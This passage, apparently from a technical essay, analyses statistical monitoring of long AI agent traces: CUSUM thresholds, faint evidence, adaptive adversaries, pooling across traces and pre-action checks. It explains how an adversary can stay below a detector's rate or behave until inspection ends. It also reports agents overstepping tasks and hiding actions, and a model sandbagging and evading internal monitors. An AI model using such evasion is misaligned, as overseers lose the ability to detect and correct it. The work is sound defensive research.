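A flag after two clean windows gives R = 40, and a flag, then a clean window, then another flag gives R = 277. Any fixed threshold between those values reproduces the two-flag rule. When the onset is encountered at random, the exactly optimal test instead adjusts its threshold to the latest likelihood ratios, because waiting for one more observation is sometimes better.

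If the alarm has to come at the first unsafe observation, Tajer and Heydari confirm that the best rule judges each observation by itself. For a monitor that outputs only flags, this rule raises the alarm at the first flag, which causes a false alarm on 54.5% of safe traces. For the least favorable onset, they prove that a fixed threshold is close to optimal only when the time limit grows beyond the scale of ln γ / D, which is about ten windows in the example. They assume independent observations and known distributions.

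A developer who doesn't know in advance how long an unsafe span will be can run several detectors, each with a different memory. If four detectors share one limit on false alarms, each gets a quarter of it, which raises each detector's threshold by about ln 4 = 1.4 nats. A detector then needs one or two more unsafe windows to reach its threshold, which a long span provides, but a short span may end first.

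### Evidence spread thinly

Misbehavior can also last for the entire trace and barely raise the suspicion scores. Suppose the example monitor flags 3% of unsafe windows instead of 40%, with the rate on safe windows still at 2%. Each unsafe window then gives on average

D = 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.02) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.98) = 0.0022 nats.

At that rate, collecting 9.21 nats takes nearly 4,200 windows, but a million-token trace has only 39. The expected number of flags in the whole trace rises only from 0.78 to 1.17.

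This estimate assumes a CUSUM designed for a 3% flag rate. The example CUSUM, designed for 40%, would take around 20,000 windows, because its sum tends to fall whenever the monitor flags fewer than 14% of windows. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) estimates the new distribution from recent observations instead of relying on a preset rate. But 39 windows with about one flag in total are too few to estimate a small increase.

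For faint changes, the formula ln γ / D is itself inaccurate. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, show that it no longer holds when the difference between safe and unsafe observations shrinks as γ grows. An earlier paper by the same team, *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025), uses exact formulas for a continuous version of CUSUM with threshold h:

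average run length = (eʰ − h − 1) / D

detection delay = (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / D.

With D = 0.0022 and an average run length of 10,000 windows, h is about 3.3 and the delay is about 1,000 windows. The simpler estimate is too high because a threshold of 9.21 makes false alarms far rarer than the developer asked for. Even so, the delay is more than 25 times the length of the trace.

The damage before an alarm still has a limit, because a change that is harder to see also does less harm per step. The continuous-time paper defines damage as the size of the change times the expected delay, and finds that the largest possible damage grows with √γ. Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore raises the worst-case damage about tenfold. This assumes that more harmful changes are easier to see, which needn't be true of an agent, since leaking one password does great harm and leaves little evidence.

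### Excess harm against an adaptive adversary

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (October 2026) proves a similar square-root limit for an adversary that watches the monitor and adapts to it. The paper counts whole episodes, such as single tasks, and records whether each contained a harmful event.

The paper first considers an evaluator that certifies a system and then stops inspecting it. An adversary that behaves normally until inspection ends can then cause harm in proportion to the number of uninspected episodes. A stricter test can't prevent this, because there is no misbehavior to observe before inspection ends. In an experiment with simulated banking tasks, an active adversary caused violations in 96 of 192 tasks after certification, while matched runs without interference had none in 191. A monitor that stops reading a trace after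 a clean opening has the same weakness.

The alternative is to keep monitoring. Suppose harmful events normally occur in at most a share p₀ of episodes, and the system will run for H episodes. The monitor calculates a likelihood ratio against p₀ for each of H higher rates, then averages the ratios. It permanently stops the system when the average reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, at most a share α of unattacked runs trigger a false alarm.

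The paper proves that the number of events above the expected p₀ per episode can never exceed

√(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀).

The argument has four steps:

1. Before the alarm, the average of the H likelihood ratios is below 1/α, so each single ratio is below H/α.
2. In the main case, one of the H rates lies very close to the observed rate p̂. The logarithm of its ratio is almost t times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p̂ from p₀, so that product is below ln(H/α) + ε after t episodes.
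3. The divergence is always at least 2(p̂ − p₀)².
4. The excess t(p̂ − p₀) is therefore below √(½t(ln(H/α) + ε)). The episode that triggers the alarm can add one more event.

The ln H term in the formula accounts for running H tests together. With p₀ = 0.225, α = 5% and 100 episodes, the limit is 21.6 excess events. In an exact calculation for one simulated robot task, the best adaptive adversary achieves 13.7. Doubling the number of episodes to 200 raises this to about 19.8, a factor of 1.44, which is close to the square root of 2.

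A monitor that tests for only one higher rate does much worse. At the paper's rate of 88%, the adversary could cause 35.2 excess events in 100 episodes. The evidence tends to fall when fewer than 58% of episodes contain an event, so an adversary can stay below that rate and cause harm that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The example CUSUM has the same weakness below its 14% flag rate.

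The paper also tested both monitors on live agents doing banking tasks, against an adversary that knew the rule and saw the current evidence. In runs of 24 tasks, violations fell from 12.00 without a monitor to 4.71 with the single-rate monitor and 3.81 with the averaged one. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without interference. But the averaged monitor stopped nearly every attacked run, and the agents completed about half as many tasks, so part of the reduction came from the agents doing less work.

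The square-root limit requires trustworthy records of what happened in each episode, but a trace monitor has only suspicion scores. The limit also covers only harm above p₀, not all harm above the true harmless rate. If the true rate is 0.10 and the developer sets p₀ to 0.225, another 12.5 events per 100 episodes can go unnoticed, and these extra events grow linearly with the number of episodes. The limit also gives every event the same weight, although a single one may be catastrophic.

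The result is useful mainly over many episodes and gives almost no protection when applied to one trace. If we count flagged windows as events, with p₀ = 0.02, α = 1% and 39 windows, the formula allows 21 more flags than expected.

### Better scores

More accurate window scores would help wherever the unsafe content appears. If the monitor flagged 80% of unsafe windows instead of 40%, the two-flag rule would catch 90% of three-window spans instead of 35%.

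Fewer false flags help too. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe windows instead of 2%, each flag would be worth 5.3 nats. Two flags close together would then reach the CUSUM's threshold of 9.21, so it would catch 35% of three-window spans and still have an average run length of at least 10,000 windows. A stronger model may give better scores. In an experiment described in METR's February 2026 progress report, the monitor's strength relative to the agent affected how accurately it detected side tasks.

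### Pooling evidence across traces

Evidence too weak to raise an alarm in one trace can add up across many. In the example with a 3% flag rate, the 1,000 windows needed for an alarm amount to 26 traces of a million tokens each. If an update made every trace slightly worse, a company running 10,000 traces a day could notice within minutes.

Pooling can also connect traces from the same user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studied users who split a harmful job into separate, harmless-looking queries. Detectors that checked one prompt at a time performed poorly, while defenses that tracked a user's whole stream of queries showed promise. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that finds patterns in conversations with Claude by grouping similar ones across accounts. In one large group, many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and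 further investigation showed that they were reselling access to Claude.

This works only if the developer groups the right traces. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) observes that the monitors that succeeded earlier could see the whole history over which the attacker combined answers. Traces are easier to group when the model itself misbehaves, because the developer knows which model wrote each one. But if the group is too broad, the signal is diluted again. If only one trace in 1,000 has the 3% flag rate, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.001%.

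### Checks before irreversible actions

Pooling doesn't undo harm. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes, nobody can recall stolen data. A developer can instead require a check before each hard-to-reverse action, such as sending files outside the company or deleting a database. The check then happens before the action, even if harmless work separates it from the agent's earlier steps.

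If five of the 500 tool calls in a million-token trace are irreversible, reading the entire prefix before each of those five takes at most five million tokens, compared with about 250 million for doing so before every call. The monitor also has far fewer chances to raise a false alarm, so it can use a lower threshold. But it may still miss the evidence in a long prefix, and the developer has to know which actions need a check, which is difficult when an action looks routine, as the backup did in the earlier website example.

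### Whether models choose where to misbehave

Worst-case guarantees matter most if agents deliberately misbehave where a monitor is weak. As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to hide something. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. The list leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and companies may not have noticed or reported worse cases.

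Planning to evade a monitor can leave evidence. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But if monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

That protection is weaker if a model can keep its plans out of its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words. None succeeded more than 15.4% of the time, and models did worse when they reasoned for longer. These tests only roughly measure a model's ability to hide a plan.

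The controllability score rose quickly in later models, from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the model is also less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to. OpenAI responded by monitoring all external use of the model that involves tools.

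These results show that models are becoming more able to evade monitors, not that they are inclined to. But a lack of observed evasion is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. None of these tests measured whether a model chooses where in a long trace to misbehave. A developer could start by checking whether misbehavior in known incidents tends to begin where the monitor is weakest, although the data would not include incidents the monitor missed.
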